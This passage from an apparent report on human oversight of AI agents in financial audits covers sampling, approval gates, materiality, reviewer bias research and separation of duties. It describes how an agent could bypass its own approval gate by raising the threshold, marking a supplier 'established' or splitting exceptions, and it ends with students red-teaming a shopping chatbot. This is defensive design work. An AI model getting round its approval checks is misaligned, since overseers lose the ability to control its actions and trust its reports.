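Like the gate, the method is poor at detecting understatement. If a clerk enters a $400,000 invoice as $4,000, its chance of selection falls to 1.6%. GAO auditors therefore use monetary-unit sampling when the error in an item can't exceed its recorded amount. To find understated debts, they can sample payments made after year-end, like the one that revealed Brackwell's unrecorded roof repair. If they expect large understatements among recorded items, the manual generally recommends classical variables sampling, which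 estimates the total from the differences between recorded and correct amounts.

### An annual allowance in a daily audit

Tolerable misstatement of $750,000 covers a full year, but audit software may determine every evening whether to continue. The team has to choose how much of that amount to allow each day.

In the first case, the surcharges that the agent notices add $4,800 of error a day over 250 working days. In the second, Brackwell's only error all year is a $12,000 duplicate invoice in January. The table compares four rules for stopping the agent until a person has reviewed the errors.

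| The agent stops when | $4,800 of surcharges a day | One $12,000 duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The day's errors exceed $750,000 | Never; errors reach $1.2m | Never |
| The day's errors exceed $3,000 | Day 1 | The day it appears |
| The year's errors exceed $750,000 | Day 157 | Never |
| The year's errors exceed $100,000 plus $2,600 for each day so far | Day 46, at about $221,000 | Never |

The first rule resets the full annual allowance every morning. The second divides the allowance equally among the days, so the agent stops for a duplicate that is small relative to the annual total. Brackwell could have 62 such duplicates and stay within $750,000. A running total avoids both problems, and the last rule makes it more useful by raising the limit during the year.

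The initial $100,000 is a judgement. A higher amount would interrupt the agent less often, but the team would detect repeated errors later. The team might also set a lower amount in December than in June, because Brackwell has less time to correct December's errors before it publishes its accounts.

The software can also sample throughout the year, selecting every 250,000th dollar as invoices arrive, so the sample grows when Brackwell buys more. The surcharge that produces no exceptions would turn up in the sample about once every 26 working days, after roughly $125,000 of errors. The team would then look for its cause instead of waiting for the full 960 selections.

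However, checking the results every evening creates a statistical problem. An ordinary 95% confidence level applies to a sample whose size the auditor fixed beforehand. If she checks each day and stops as soon as the result looks good enough, she has many chances to stop on a lucky result. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that avoids this. It calculates a range for the misstated share of the money after each item, and the stated confidence covers all of these ranges together, so the auditor can stop whenever the range is narrow enough.

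Shekhar and colleagues' method can also use an AI system's predictions about which transactions are wrong. They assume that nobody knows how accurate the system will be on a new company's records. Accurate predictions narrow the range faster, and the method learns to ignore predictions that are unrelated to the real errors. But the method starts with a fixed list of transactions, so Brackwell's auditor would probably apply it to a month that has closed. It also assumes that no misstatement exceeds the recorded amount, so it has the same weakness against understatement.

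### When the profit forecast falls

Brackwell's auditor calculates overall materiality early in the year, before she knows the year's profit. Suppose dairy farmers postpone their orders, and by the end of September the profit forecast has fallen from $20m to $12m. If she keeps the same percentages, the amounts change as follows.

| | Forecast in January | Forecast at the end of September |
|---|---|---|
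| Pre-tax profit | $20m | $12m |
| Overall materiality | $1,000,000 | $600,000 |
| Tolerable misstatement | $750,000 | $450,000 |
| Sampling interval | $250,000 | $150,000 |
| Selections for the year | 960 | 1,600 |

The PCAOB requires auditors to re-evaluate materiality when they based it on estimates that differ significantly from actual results. Events that don't change profit can also require it, such as a large new contract that may draw investors' attention to a part of the business that the company reports separately in its accounts. If the re-evaluation lowers the materiality amount, the auditor must consider the effect on her risk assessments and tests, and change the tests as necessary.

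She has to revisit conclusions that depended on the old amount, but not everything the agent has cleared. For example, a group of uncorrected errors totalling $700,000 was below overall materiality in August and is above it in October. If the team derived its $50,000 gate from the clearly trivial amount, set at 5% of materiality, the gate falls to $30,000, and invoices between the two amounts may need review. A gate based on the cost of review might not need to change.

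The sample is harder to correct. If Brackwell has recorded $180m of small invoices by the end of September, the auditor has made 720 selections. At the new interval she would have needed 1,200, so she is 480 short for months that have already closed. The European Commission lets auditors of EU funds adjust a sample spread over several periods by recalculating it either for every period or only for the later ones. Brackwell's auditor would save work by taking all the extra selections from the last quarter, but she would learn little from them about an error that ended in June.

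Reopening old decisions is practical only if the software has kept enough information. For each cleared item, it should store the amount, the evidence, the cause it assigned and the threshold in force at the time. The auditor can then search for decisions that the new amounts affect without rerunning nine months of work.

Having the software recalculate materiality every night would be a mistake. A forecast that moved between $19m and $21m would move materiality between $950,000 and $1.05m, even though nothing important to investors had changed. It makes more sense for the software to alert the auditor when the forecast changes by a set percentage, and for her to decide whether the change calls for a new amount or is a one-off that she should exclude from normal profit.

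### Purchases just below the limit

A threshold can also change the amounts that people submit. Most of the evidence comes from government purchasing. In *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, Carril (2022) studied American federal contracts, which have fewer rules and less oversight below a certain amount. Using a change in that amount, he found that contracts bunched at the threshold. The extra scrutiny above it distorted the value of some contracts and discouraged other purchases altogether.

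*Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) examines a reform that let public bodies preselect possible contractors for contracts below newly introduced thresholds. The paper compares contract values before and after the reform, which helps to separate the effect of the thresholds from existing habits such as a preference for round numbers. Contracts bunched just below the new thresholds, particularly in construction and services. An earlier version of the paper reports that the manipulation tripled the probability that an anonymous firm won a contract just below the threshold.

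Tas (2019) found a high probability of such bunching at 10–13% of the public authorities he examined in European Union data. Where bunching was likely, prices for contracts below the threshold were 18–28% higher on average.

People can stay below a limit by splitting a purchase. IACRC's *Potential Scheme*, a page in an anti-corruption guide for investigators, gives the example of a project that requires competitive bids for contracts above $100,000. An official divides a single purchase of labour and materials into two $99,000 contracts. According to IACRC, people also split purchases to avoid senior management review or to help conceal kickbacks and invented suppliers.

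These studies concern public officials and purchasing rules, and an audit gate inside a company may have a weaker effect. Brackwell's employees may not know where the gate is, though they could work it out from which invoices lead to questions. Bunching isn't proof of dishonesty. Carril found that the contracts under more scrutiny performed worse afterwards, so some officials may have avoided the rules to get a better result. If Brackwell had 180 invoices between $45,000 and $50,000 but only 60 between $50,000 and $55,000, the auditor would have a good reason to investigate but not enough evidence to reach a conclusion.

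The software can make splitting harder by adding related invoices together before it applies the gate. Two $49,000 invoices from the same supplier in the same month would then count as $98,000. Someone could still avoid the gate by splitting the amount across two suppliers or two months.

Random checks can pick up split purchases even if nobody has recognised the trick. In the monetary-unit sample, a $49,000 invoice has a nearly 20% chance of selection, so the chance of selecting at least one of a pair is a little over a third. If an employee splits ten purchases this way, the chance of selecting at least one of the 20 invoices is about 99%, compared with zero under the fixed gate alone.

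A team could also keep the gate threshold secret or vary it, so that employees wouldn't know which amounts were safe. This is plausible because people in the procurement studies responded to limits they knew, but the studies didn't test secret limits. A secret threshold is also less transparent than a simple fixed amount. A better arrangement is to review every invoice of $50,000 or more and set a lower, unannounced threshold at random each week. The software should record each week's threshold before that week's invoices arrive, so that the auditor can later prove that nobody chose it to let a particular invoice through.

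## Decisions that need a person whatever the amount

Some of the most important decisions in an audit aren't tied to a transaction amount. Brackwell's ledger has no entry for whether the company will survive another year or whether its finance director is telling the truth, so a gate based on amounts can't hold either question for human review. To decide which decisions need a person regardless of amount, an audit team can start with what the auditing standards require of the auditor in charge.

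### What the auditor in charge must do and record

Under *AS 1201*, an American auditing standard from the PCAOB, the engagement partner has primary responsibility for an audit. She may ask colleagues to help her supervise, but their help doesn't reduce her responsibility. The supervisors tell team members what each test is for and how to perform it, direct them to raise significant problems, and review their work, which should establish whether each test achieved its objective and whether the results support the conclusions. Supervisors should look more closely where the risk of misstatement is high or a team member has less skill.

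The partner must review enough of the file, though not necessarily all of it, to determine that the team carried out the audit as planned, that the significant judgments were appropriate and that the evidence supports the report. Her review should include the "significant findings or issues". The PCAOB's *AS 1215* lists examples of these, including the choice of accounting principles, serious weaknesses in controls, the evaluation of uncorrected misstatements, disagreements within the team, significant changes in the risk assessment and anything that could alter the wording of the report. Few of these depend on the size of a transaction, so the list is the closest thing in the American standards to a set of review triggers based on the kind of matter.

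AS 1215 also requires the audit file to show who did the work, who reviewed it and when, in enough detail for an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand it. The auditor must keep information that contradicts the final conclusion on a significant matter. If an agent marks a supplier as possibly fictitious on Monday and clears it on Tuesday after an email from the payables department, Monday's finding may belong in the file. The partner and other supervisors must finish their reviews before the firm releases its report. The firm then has 14 days to assemble the final file and must keep it for at least seven years.

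An amount trigger is easy to document under these rules. If the team inspects every item over a set amount, it only has to record that amount and the population, such as all checks over $10,000 in October's payments journal. If an agent chooses the items, the team would probably have to list each one.

AS 1000, the general standard in *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, requires auditors to use professional judgment by applying their training, knowledge and experience to reach well-reasoned conclusions. It says they should become competent through education, supervised experience and continuing training, including in ethics. These requirements assume a human auditor, whom an agent can supply with evidence and a draft, though it can't hold the auditor's qualifications.

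The international standards set similar requirements. ISA 200 requires auditors to exercise professional judgement and scepticism throughout the audit. ISA 220 (Revised) makes the engagement partner responsible for the audit's quality and requires her to be involved enough throughout to determine whether the significant judgements are appropriate. A partner who first opened the file on the last day would not meet that requirement, even if the file was in good order.

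According to Grant Thornton Malta, participants at roundtables the IAASB held in 2025 thought these standards were a strong basis for dealing with AI but wanted more practical guidance on applying them. The IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Guide Series* began in November 2026, but the guide on using and overseeing AI tools within an individual audit isn't due until April or May 2027.

The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards*, in force since January 2025, place similar duties on the head of the internal audit department. She must approve final reports before the department issues them. If she concludes that management has accepted more risk than the organisation can tolerate, she must discuss it with senior managers and, if they don't resolve it, take it to the board. This duty can apply even when the accounts contain no errors. For example, Brackwell's managers might knowingly let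 one clerk both set up and pay suppliers because a second clerk would cost too much, and the head of internal audit would have to decide whether to tell the board.

### Six judgments, from materiality to the opinion

The PCAOB's standards place most duties on "the auditor", a term that covers both accounting firms and the people who work for them. The standards don't list decisions that software is barred from making. A firm that reserves a judgment for a named person is therefore inferring the need for one, usually sensibly, from the duties to supervise and evaluate.

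In the table, a related party is a person or business with close enough ties to the company to influence its dealings, such as a firm that a director owns. A going concern is a company that can be expected to stay in business for the near future.

| Judgment | What the PCAOB's standards require | What a firm might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall materiality | The auditor sets an amount and re-evaluates it if circumstances change | Software may calculate the amount, but a person approves it and every change |
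| Fraud risk | Key team members discuss how fraud could occur, and auditors stay alert for signs of it | An agent stops at any sign of intent and contacts nobody at the company |
| Related parties | The auditor evaluates whether the company has identified, accounted for and disclosed them properly | Any newly discovered related party goes to a person |
| Going concern | The auditor evaluates whether there is substantial doubt that the company can continue for up to a year after the date of the accounts | A person examines the forecasts and decides on the conclusion |
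| Uncorrected misstatements | The auditor weighs their size and nature and records the factors she considered | A person sees the whole list before the team accepts any of it |
| Opinion | The firm expresses an opinion or states that it can't, and the partner determines that the evidence supports the conclusion | No agent can release the report |

A PCAOB inspector could fault a firm for failing to evaluate whether Brackwell is a going concern, but could not fault it solely for letting an agent draft the evaluation.

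The partner may approve overall materiality in less than an hour, but the figure affects every test that follows. An agent that used 1% of revenue and proposed $4m for Brackwell instead of $1m would do more damage than one that misread a hundred invoices.

Fraud differs from error in intent, which an auditor often has to infer from how people behave. Under AS 1000, auditors should not assume that managers are either honest or dishonest. Software can find a supplier that shares a bank account with an employee, but a person has to decide whom to ask for an explanation and whether to believe it. If the finance director committed the fraud, the agent's usual query to the finance department would alert the director. The approval gate for suspected fraud should therefore come before the agent sends another email.

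Related parties are difficult to audit because the company itself supplies the list of them. Suppose Brackwell paid $6,000 to a consultancy, and the auditor learns that a director's husband owns the consultancy and that Brackwell left it off the list. The payment is small, but she now has reason to doubt the rest of the list and perhaps other statements from the person who prepared it. Stopping only that payment would not resolve these doubts. A person should decide how much of the earlier work relied on the list and whether the team must repeat it.

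Whether a company is a going concern depends on future events. If Brackwell's profit falls to $12m and its bank can demand repayment of a loan whenever profit is below $19.98m, the company might run out of cash. An agent can calculate how long the money would last, but it can't look up whether the bank will waive its right, whether farmers will resume buying in the spring or whether management would sell a factory. The conclusion can also change the outcome, because a published warning may lead suppliers to ask for payment in advance. Managers will often press the auditor to leave the warning out, and she has to be able to resist them.

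The partner should see uncorrected misstatements together because some patterns, such as selective correction by management, appear only in the full list. Small errors may also matter because of what they conceal.

The audit opinion draws on all of this, and American rules already require a second person to approve it. Someone from outside the audit team, either a partner or a person equally qualified, must review the team's significant judgments before the firm may release its report.

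KPMG's trial on a British listed company shows how people and agents might divide the work. The Irish Times reports that more than 100 agents gathered and analysed data, documented it and drafted conclusions. Staff set the agents' objectives, told them about the company's business and earlier audits, checked their work periodically and challenged their conclusions. In one area, a person had to intervene because an agent had failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents. An audit partner then signed off the experimental audit, but KPMG didn't rely on it for the real opinion. The trial is therefore useful evidence of what agents can draft, but not of how carefully a partner reads those drafts when her licence depends on the result.

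### The argument from accountability

If the standards don't literally forbid an agent to make these judgments, a firm needs a reason to reserve them. The usual one is accountability, and it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone must answer for the audit.
2. Software can't be that someone, because nobody can sanction it.
3. Whoever answers must understand the work and be able to refuse it.
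4. A person must therefore approve the judgments that carry the conclusion.

Regulators hold the human auditor responsible for the audit. India's audit regulator, the National Financial Reporting Authority, called this responsibility "non-delegable" in July 2026 and said auditors may not blame a tool for a wrong conclusion, according to Financial Express' *NFRA’s first tech guidance warns auditors of AI risks*. *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies*, from the Scottish accountancy institute ICAS, likewise places ultimate responsibility on the human auditor. Otherwise, if a company's accounts turned out to be false and the auditor's only explanation was that a model had scored them as low risk, investors would have nobody to pursue.

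The second premise is true, but it doesn't show that a person must approve these decisions. A regulator can fine an auditor or bar her from practice, whereas an agent has no money or licence to lose. But regulators can also fine accounting firms, and American audit reports carry the firm's signature, while the partner's name appears in a separate filing. A firm could answer for its software as a carmaker answers for its brakes, without any employee approving each use. The case for human approval therefore depends on the third premise.

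Partners already sign for work they haven't inspected. If "understand the work" meant inspecting all of it, hardly any large audit would meet that requirement. The audit of a large group may involve accounting firms in several countries. Under AS 1201, the lead auditor tells the other firms in writing what to test, then reviews documents she has specified. If one of those firms supervises another, she may take its review into account and do less herself. She may also rely on a specialist whose calculations she couldn't reproduce, such as an engineer who estimates how much ore a mine contains. Her team checks whether the findings fit the other evidence and asks for more work if they don't.

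A weaker version avoids this objection. It requires the partner to know how the team and its tools produced the important conclusions, be able to test those conclusions against other evidence, and have the authority to stop. The rules on other accounting firms support a similar limit. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2101*, the factors that determine whether a firm can act as lead auditor include the importance and risk of the part it audits itself and how far it supervises the others. A firm that audited only one small warehouse would be unlikely to qualify as lead auditor for the whole of Brackwell. These rules weren't written for software, which counts as the firm's own tool, but the same concern applies to a partner who does little more than sign the report.

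Relying on an agent also differs from relying on a colleague. AS 1201 makes every team member responsible for raising disagreements about significant accounting and auditing matters. A junior who thinks the partner is wrong can say so, record her dissent and later explain it to an inspector. A firm can program an agent to report doubts, but the agent has no career at risk if it fails to. Supervisors must also consider each team member's knowledge, skill and ability. They can look at a colleague's qualifications and past work, but they have to test an agent, and test it again when the model changes.

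Madeleine Clare Elish raises a more serious problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure even when the operator had little control. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude suddenly had to do so. Much of the blame fell on them, although the automation had contributed to both the emergency and their lack of practice.

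An audit partner could end up in the same position. Suppose she receives the agent's conclusion on whether Brackwell is a going concern at nine in the evening, with 300 pages of supporting documents, and the company publishes its accounts the next morning. She is allowed to refuse, but she has no time to check the cash forecast, no second team to redo it, and a client who will be furious about a delay. Her signature gives the regulator somebody to punish without giving investors much protection. It may even leave investors worse off if the firm takes less care over its software because a partner will sign for the result.

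Elish's point makes the third premise a condition that a firm has to meet, but it doesn't defeat the argument. The partner needs the evidence early enough to test it, staff who can redo a piece of work, and a firm that won't penalise her for missing a deadline. Responsibility should also extend to whoever bought the tool, set the gates and decided how many files each reviewer would get. The Indian regulator similarly wants firms to validate tools before use, keep monitoring them afterwards and re-approve them when necessary, according to Business Standard's *AI cannot replace auditor judgement, flags automation bias in audits*.

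Even with these conditions, the argument supports human approval only for the judgments the conclusion depends on, and gives no reason for a partner to approve each steel invoice. The argument is about who should answer for a decision. Only evidence can settle whether a partner's approval makes errors less likely.

### Christina Ho's case for machines checking machines

Christina Ho, a former PCAOB board member, thinks auditors should rely much more on software to check other software. She is now chief assurance officer of Oath CPAs, an audit firm built around AI. In CFO Upside's *Christina Ho Has Questions About Your Audit Bill*, she describes the aim as "machine checking machine" with a human who stays involved and accountable. Oath connects directly to a client's accounting system, bank and document stores, and tests every transaction after each monthly or quarterly close, so it can find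 problems earlier. The engagement partner, who must be a certified public accountant (CPA), signs the opinion.

The arithmetic supports her position where the work consists of comparing records. Suppose 200 of Brackwell's 200,000 invoices are wrong and the errors are spread evenly. A person who reviews only the 600 largest would, on average, see fewer than one of them. A second system could recheck all 200,000 overnight. If the first agent missed 20 of the 200 errors and the second system independently missed a tenth of those, two would remain undetected.

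Direct connections also reduce an old weakness in auditing, that the client prepares much of the evidence. Brackwell's finance director would find it harder to alter a balance that comes straight from the bank than a statement she forwards. Software can also leave a fuller record than a junior auditor. According to The Irish Times, KPMG's head of audit in Britain said that its system recorded agents' interactions with documents down to individual characters and the time of each. A partner could use such a record to inspect any conclusion she doubted, so Ho can argue that her model meets the third premise better than a conventional audit does.

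FEI (2026), an American association of finance executives, lists four ways companies can control AI in their own financial reporting, alone or in combination. Two of these are human intervention at important decisions and comparison with an independent "challenger" model.

Ho has a business interest in this argument. Oath charges 25% less for audits than traditional firms, and she encourages finance chiefs to ask their auditors when fees will fall. But she names invented output and automation bias as her biggest concerns, and says she doesn't expect an audit ever to become a matter of pushing a button.

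A second system is a weaker check if it runs on the same model as the first, because it may misread the same contract in the same way. In the Brackwell example, if the checker missed 80% of the errors that the first agent missed, 16 would remain instead of two. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026), a guide for companies that use agents in their own accounts, warns that one flaw in a shared model can affect every agent at once, and that an agent may accept another's wrong output because checking it isn't part of its task.

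Having machines check machines also works best when there is a correct answer to compare with. An auditor can check whether an invoice matches a delivery note, but can't know before signing whether Brackwell's bank will be patient. Two models that agree about the bank may have learned the same optimistic bias from similar text. Ho's approach therefore suits most transactions, but a person still has to decide on fraud, going concern and the audit opinion. This is closer to Ho's own position than it sounds, because she expects human judgment to distinguish audit firms once they all have the same software.

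### Keeping an agent from approving its own work

Companies have long practised separation of duties, in which one person enters an invoice and another approves it, so that one person can't easily commit fraud alone and a second person can catch honest mistakes. KPMG's guide warns that agents can undo this separation by combining roles once held by different people into one automated process. In its example, one agent has specialised agents match invoices, investigate discrepancies and correspond with suppliers, then sends the resolved issue for final approval.

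The same thing can happen in an audit. If one agent investigates the duplicate pump invoice, concludes that it is harmless and also decides whether that conclusion needs review, it has approved its own work. Having a second agent make that decision changes little if both use the same model, instructions and documents. The second agent should at least work from the original records without seeing the first agent's conclusion, and preferably use a different model.

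An agent also shouldn't be able to change or bypass its own approval gate. At Brackwell, it could do so by changing the $50,000 threshold, marking a new supplier as "established" or splitting one exception into several smaller ones. KPMG recommends giving agents only the access a task needs and warns that shared accounts weaken the audit trail. AS 1215 requires the file to show who did the work and who reviewed it, but if an account is shared, an inspector might be unable to tell whether a person or an agent cleared an exception.

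The auditor who wrote the agent's instructions will tend to read an ambiguous result the way she intended, so someone else should approve the conclusions that depend on those instructions.

### When the auditor's approval becomes the client's control

An external auditor must also keep auditing a company separate from helping to run it. AS 1000 requires her to be independent in fact and in appearance. She isn't independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that she couldn't judge the company impartially. The SEC's rules specifically bar her from making management decisions or performing supervisory or ongoing monitoring functions for a company she audits.

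Continuous auditing can bring an auditor close to doing management's job. Suppose Brackwell's payables manager asks the auditor for her nightly list of duplicate invoices before he releases each day's payments. After three months he stops running his own duplicate check because hers is better. The auditor hasn't approved any payments, but her software is now the control that prevents Brackwell from paying twice, so at year-end she would be judging her own work. If her staff also cleared invoices for payment, they would be making management's decisions, and her independence would be very hard to defend.

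Britain's FRC addressed a milder form of the problem in guidance published on 16 November 2026. The guidance covers auditors who share insights from AI and other technology with the companies they audit, or give those companies access to the technology. It adds no new requirements and doesn't ban the practice. The Irish Times quotes the regulator's warning of a "distinct threat" to integrity and independence if auditors use insights from AI agents to advise their clients. *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the risk is greater when the work behind an insight isn't part of the audit.

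Wraight (2026), in *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*, lists the four threats that the FRC describes. Brackwell's audit isn't subject to British rules, but it can illustrate them:

- Management: the agent recommends each day which suppliers Brackwell should pay first, and Brackwell follows the advice.
- Self-review: Brackwell redesigns its invoice process on the auditor's advice, and she then has to assess the new process.
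- Self-interest: the auditor shows Brackwell a forecasting tool that it doesn't have, which may look like a sales pitch for future work.
- Familiarity: the auditor regularly offers tips on subjects that have nothing to do with the accounts, and outsiders start to see her as too close to management.

If a standard requires the auditor to report a finding or a weakness in controls to the company's board, the FRC doesn't treat the report as a separate service or a threat to independence. Brackwell's auditor may therefore tell its audit committee about the clerk who can both set up and pay suppliers. The FRC also doesn't expect auditors to document a formal assessment of every insight they share.

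Internal auditors have more freedom to advise, since they work for the organisation. But the IIA's standards presume that an internal auditor lacks objectivity if she assesses an activity she was responsible for in the previous 12 months, so one who approved invoices in the spring shouldn't audit payables that autumn.

These rules suggest that a person should also approve any message in which an external auditor's agent recommends something. An agent that writes to Brackwell's staff every day can move from asking for a delivery note to suggesting how to file delivery notes, and then to suggesting which supplier to drop. A person should also decide whether Brackwell's managers get direct access to the audit software, because they could then produce insights that no auditor had chosen to share.

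## Whether reviewers catch errors at the gate

Requiring approval changes an audit's outcome only if reviewers sometimes correctly overrule the agent. The cost rule for Brackwell's gate assumed that a reviewer catches four out of five of the agent's errors. Research on people who check machine output suggests that the true figure could be much lower, and that it depends on what the reviewer sees and how often she finds errors.

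### How many alarms are real

As Brackwell's flagged invoices showed, even a good test raises mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a test flags 90% of wrong items and 2% of sound ones. If a share p of all items is wrong, the share of alarms that are real is

0.9 × p / (0.9 × p + 0.02 × (1 − p))

For 10,000 items, this gives:

| Items that are wrong | Wrong items flagged | Sound items flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
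|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 200 | 4% |

In the second row, fewer than 5% of alarms would be real even if the test caught every wrong item. Reducing false alarms from 2% of sound items to 0.2% would instead raise that share back to 31%, so a team that wants its reviewers to take alarms seriously should usually reduce false alarms first.

A reviewer who opens 20 alarms a day at the 4% rate finds no real errors at all on about four days in ten.

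Having an agent investigate the alarms first also makes careless review hard to detect. Suppose the agent proposes to clear 1,000 exceptions and is wrong about ten of them. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right 99% of the time. A careful colleague who catches eight of the ten errors, and overturns nothing else, approves 992. The partner in charge could hardly tell the two apart by their approval rates. The careless reviewer may not know she is careless either, because nobody tells her about the errors she let through.

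### Frequent false alarms and rare errors

People who hear many false alarms respond to fewer alarms. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were real. About nine in ten participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of real alarms, responding to about a quarter of them, for example, if they expected a quarter to be real.

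That is a bad strategy if the alarms look alike. A Brackwell reviewer who properly investigated a random 4% of her alarms would probably miss all nine real errors in the table's second row. In practice, reviewers can do better because some alarms look more suspicious than others.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (2017), Ancker and colleagues studied software reminders shown to 112 primary care clinicians. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder dropped by 30% with each additional reminder during the same patient visit. The study was observational, so patients who triggered many reminders may have differed in other ways.

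Even a reviewer who examines every item can miss errors because they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. They had learned that the answer was nearly always "no" and gave up searching sooner. Wolfe and colleagues later found a similar effect in newly trained airport screeners, so it isn't limited to volunteers with nothing at stake.

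Comparing an invoice with a contract is slower and more deliberate than scanning a picture, so the 30% figure shouldn't be applied to it. But the temptation to stop early is much the same. An auditor who has found 200 delivery notes in order has little reason to read the 201st closely.

### When the system is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. In a standard experiment, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch several gauges in a simple flight simulator. The gauges were always right. Some students also had a computer aid that usually pointed out events and recommended what to do, while the others had only the gauges.

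When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. Psychologists call the first mistake an omission error and the second a commission error. At Brackwell, an auditor makes an omission error when she misses a wrong invoice because the agent raised no exception. She makes a commission error when she approves the agent's clearance even though the file in front of her contains no delivery note.

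Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%. A partner may therefore resist bad suggestions better than a junior, but Brackwell's audit team could not assume that the partner would resist most of them.

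### Auditors who trust automation too much

Auditors are supposed to be professionally sceptical, so they might be less prone to this than students or doctors. Peters (2022), in *Auditor Automation Usage and Professional Skepticism*, had auditors rely on the same work, which they thought came from either an automated tool or a member of the audit team. They were less sceptical when they thought a tool had done it. The paper did not find that the reduced scepticism carried over into their next task.

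Auditors may also take an alarm less seriously if somebody else designed the test that raised it. In an experiment by Li, Brazel and colleagues, in *Inheriting vs. Developing Audit Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism*, an analysis of a company's sales largely agreed with its other financial data and with industry trends, except for one section that suggested possible fraud. Participants read either that they had developed the test themselves, that they had inherited it, or that they had inherited it along with a memo on how it was developed. NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* gives the results for the 173 practitioners:

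| Origin of the test | Said more work was needed and took it further |
|---|---|
| Developed by the participant | 54% |
| Inherited, with a memo on its development | 34% |
| Inherited | 26% |

Nearly everyone who reviews an AI agent's exceptions will be like the people in the bottom two rows, because a central team at the accounting firm or an outside vendor built the agent. The researchers attribute the difference to psychological ownership, meaning people feel less responsible for a tool they didn't help build.

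They recommend the memo as an easy remedy. It probably helps, but the simple percentages are weak evidence that it does. If the three groups were about equal in size, the gap between 26% and 34% is roughly five people, which could easily be chance. The gap between 26% and 54% is far too large to attribute to chance.

### Auditors who trust AI too little

Other experiments have found the opposite problem. Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, studied what auditors do when their own firm's evidence contradicts management. According to an earlier version of the study, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, the participants were 170 senior auditors from the four largest firms, with about four years' experience on average. Each played the auditor of a fictional bank that had to estimate how much its borrowers would fail to repay. The audit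 firm's evidence indicated that the bank's estimate was too low and its earnings up to $28m too high.

Some participants read that this evidence came from the firm's human valuation specialists, and others that it came from the firm's AI system. The evidence itself was identical. The researchers also varied how management had reached its own figure. In one version the bank applied detailed market data in a uniform way, and in the other it relied on the judgment of its loan officers. Each auditor then proposed an adjustment to the accounts, with these average results:

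| Management's method | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Market data applied uniformly | $19.8m | $11.2m |
| Loan officers' judgment | $22.1m | $19.9m |

When management's method looked rigorous, auditors who had the AI system's evidence proposed little more than half the adjustment that the other auditors did. The method was less rigorous than it looked, because management had used only the two most favourable of three available price indices. The difference in the second row was too small to be statistically reliable.

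The result depends somewhat on the exclusion of 29 people who couldn't correctly recall where the evidence came from or how management made its estimate. With all 199 responses included, management's method no longer had a statistically significant influence on the effect of the AI source. The experiment is also getting old. Only 4% of the participants had worked with an AI system on an audit, and auditors who use one every day may react differently.

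*What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) is the closest follow-up from 2025 and 2026, though it doesn't repeat the experiment exactly. It gave highly experienced auditors an aggressive estimate by management and advice from a human specialist who said it was aggressive. The study varied how heavily the specialist relied on AI but kept his qualifications and conclusion the same. Beforehand, each auditor ranked their professional skills and wrote about the importance of either the strongest or the weakest ones. The weakest were usually data analytics and IT.

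Auditors who had written about their weakest skills gave the advice less weight when it relied more on AI, and thought the specialist was less competent. Auditors who had written about their strongest skills did not discount the advice this way. According to Gies College of Business (2026), the participants, who came from several large Dutch firms, believed the writing exercise was unrelated to the audit task. In a second experiment, auditors who wrote about their commute gave the AI-supported advice less weight than those who wrote about their strengths.

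Peecher and colleagues conclude that auditors who feel outdated defend themselves by dismissing the technology. If so, a firm that keeps telling experienced staff how badly they need digital skills may be making them worse reviewers. Gies College of Business (2025) also reports a study by Commerford and Jenny Ulla in which auditors' reliance on an algorithm's estimates varied with how the firm described the algorithm's ability to adapt.

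Auditors trusted a tool too much in Peters's experiment and too little in Commerford's, perhaps because both groups took the easier course. Peters's auditors could rely on completed work and move on, whereas accepting the AI system's evidence in Commerford's experiment meant telling a confident client that its earnings were wrong. No experiment has compared these situations directly, but the pattern would be bad for an approval gate. A reviewer might accept the agent's conclusion that the duplicate pump invoice is harmless and discount its conclusion that Brackwell has booked one purchase twice.

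### Seventy-one people auditing a chatbot

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, September 2026) reports a study in which 71 students at an American university used AI agents to audit a shopping chatbot. Here "auditing" means searching for harmful or false answers, not examining accounts. Most of the students had never done such work. They tried to make the chatbot fail, for example by getting it to recommend a supplement in place of a medicine.

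Each student worked for 12 minutes with help from agents and 12 minutes without, and about half had the help first. One agent suggested messages to send. A second, the Detector, read the finished conversation and named any failure and its severity. A third drafted the report. The student could accept, change or reject any of their output.

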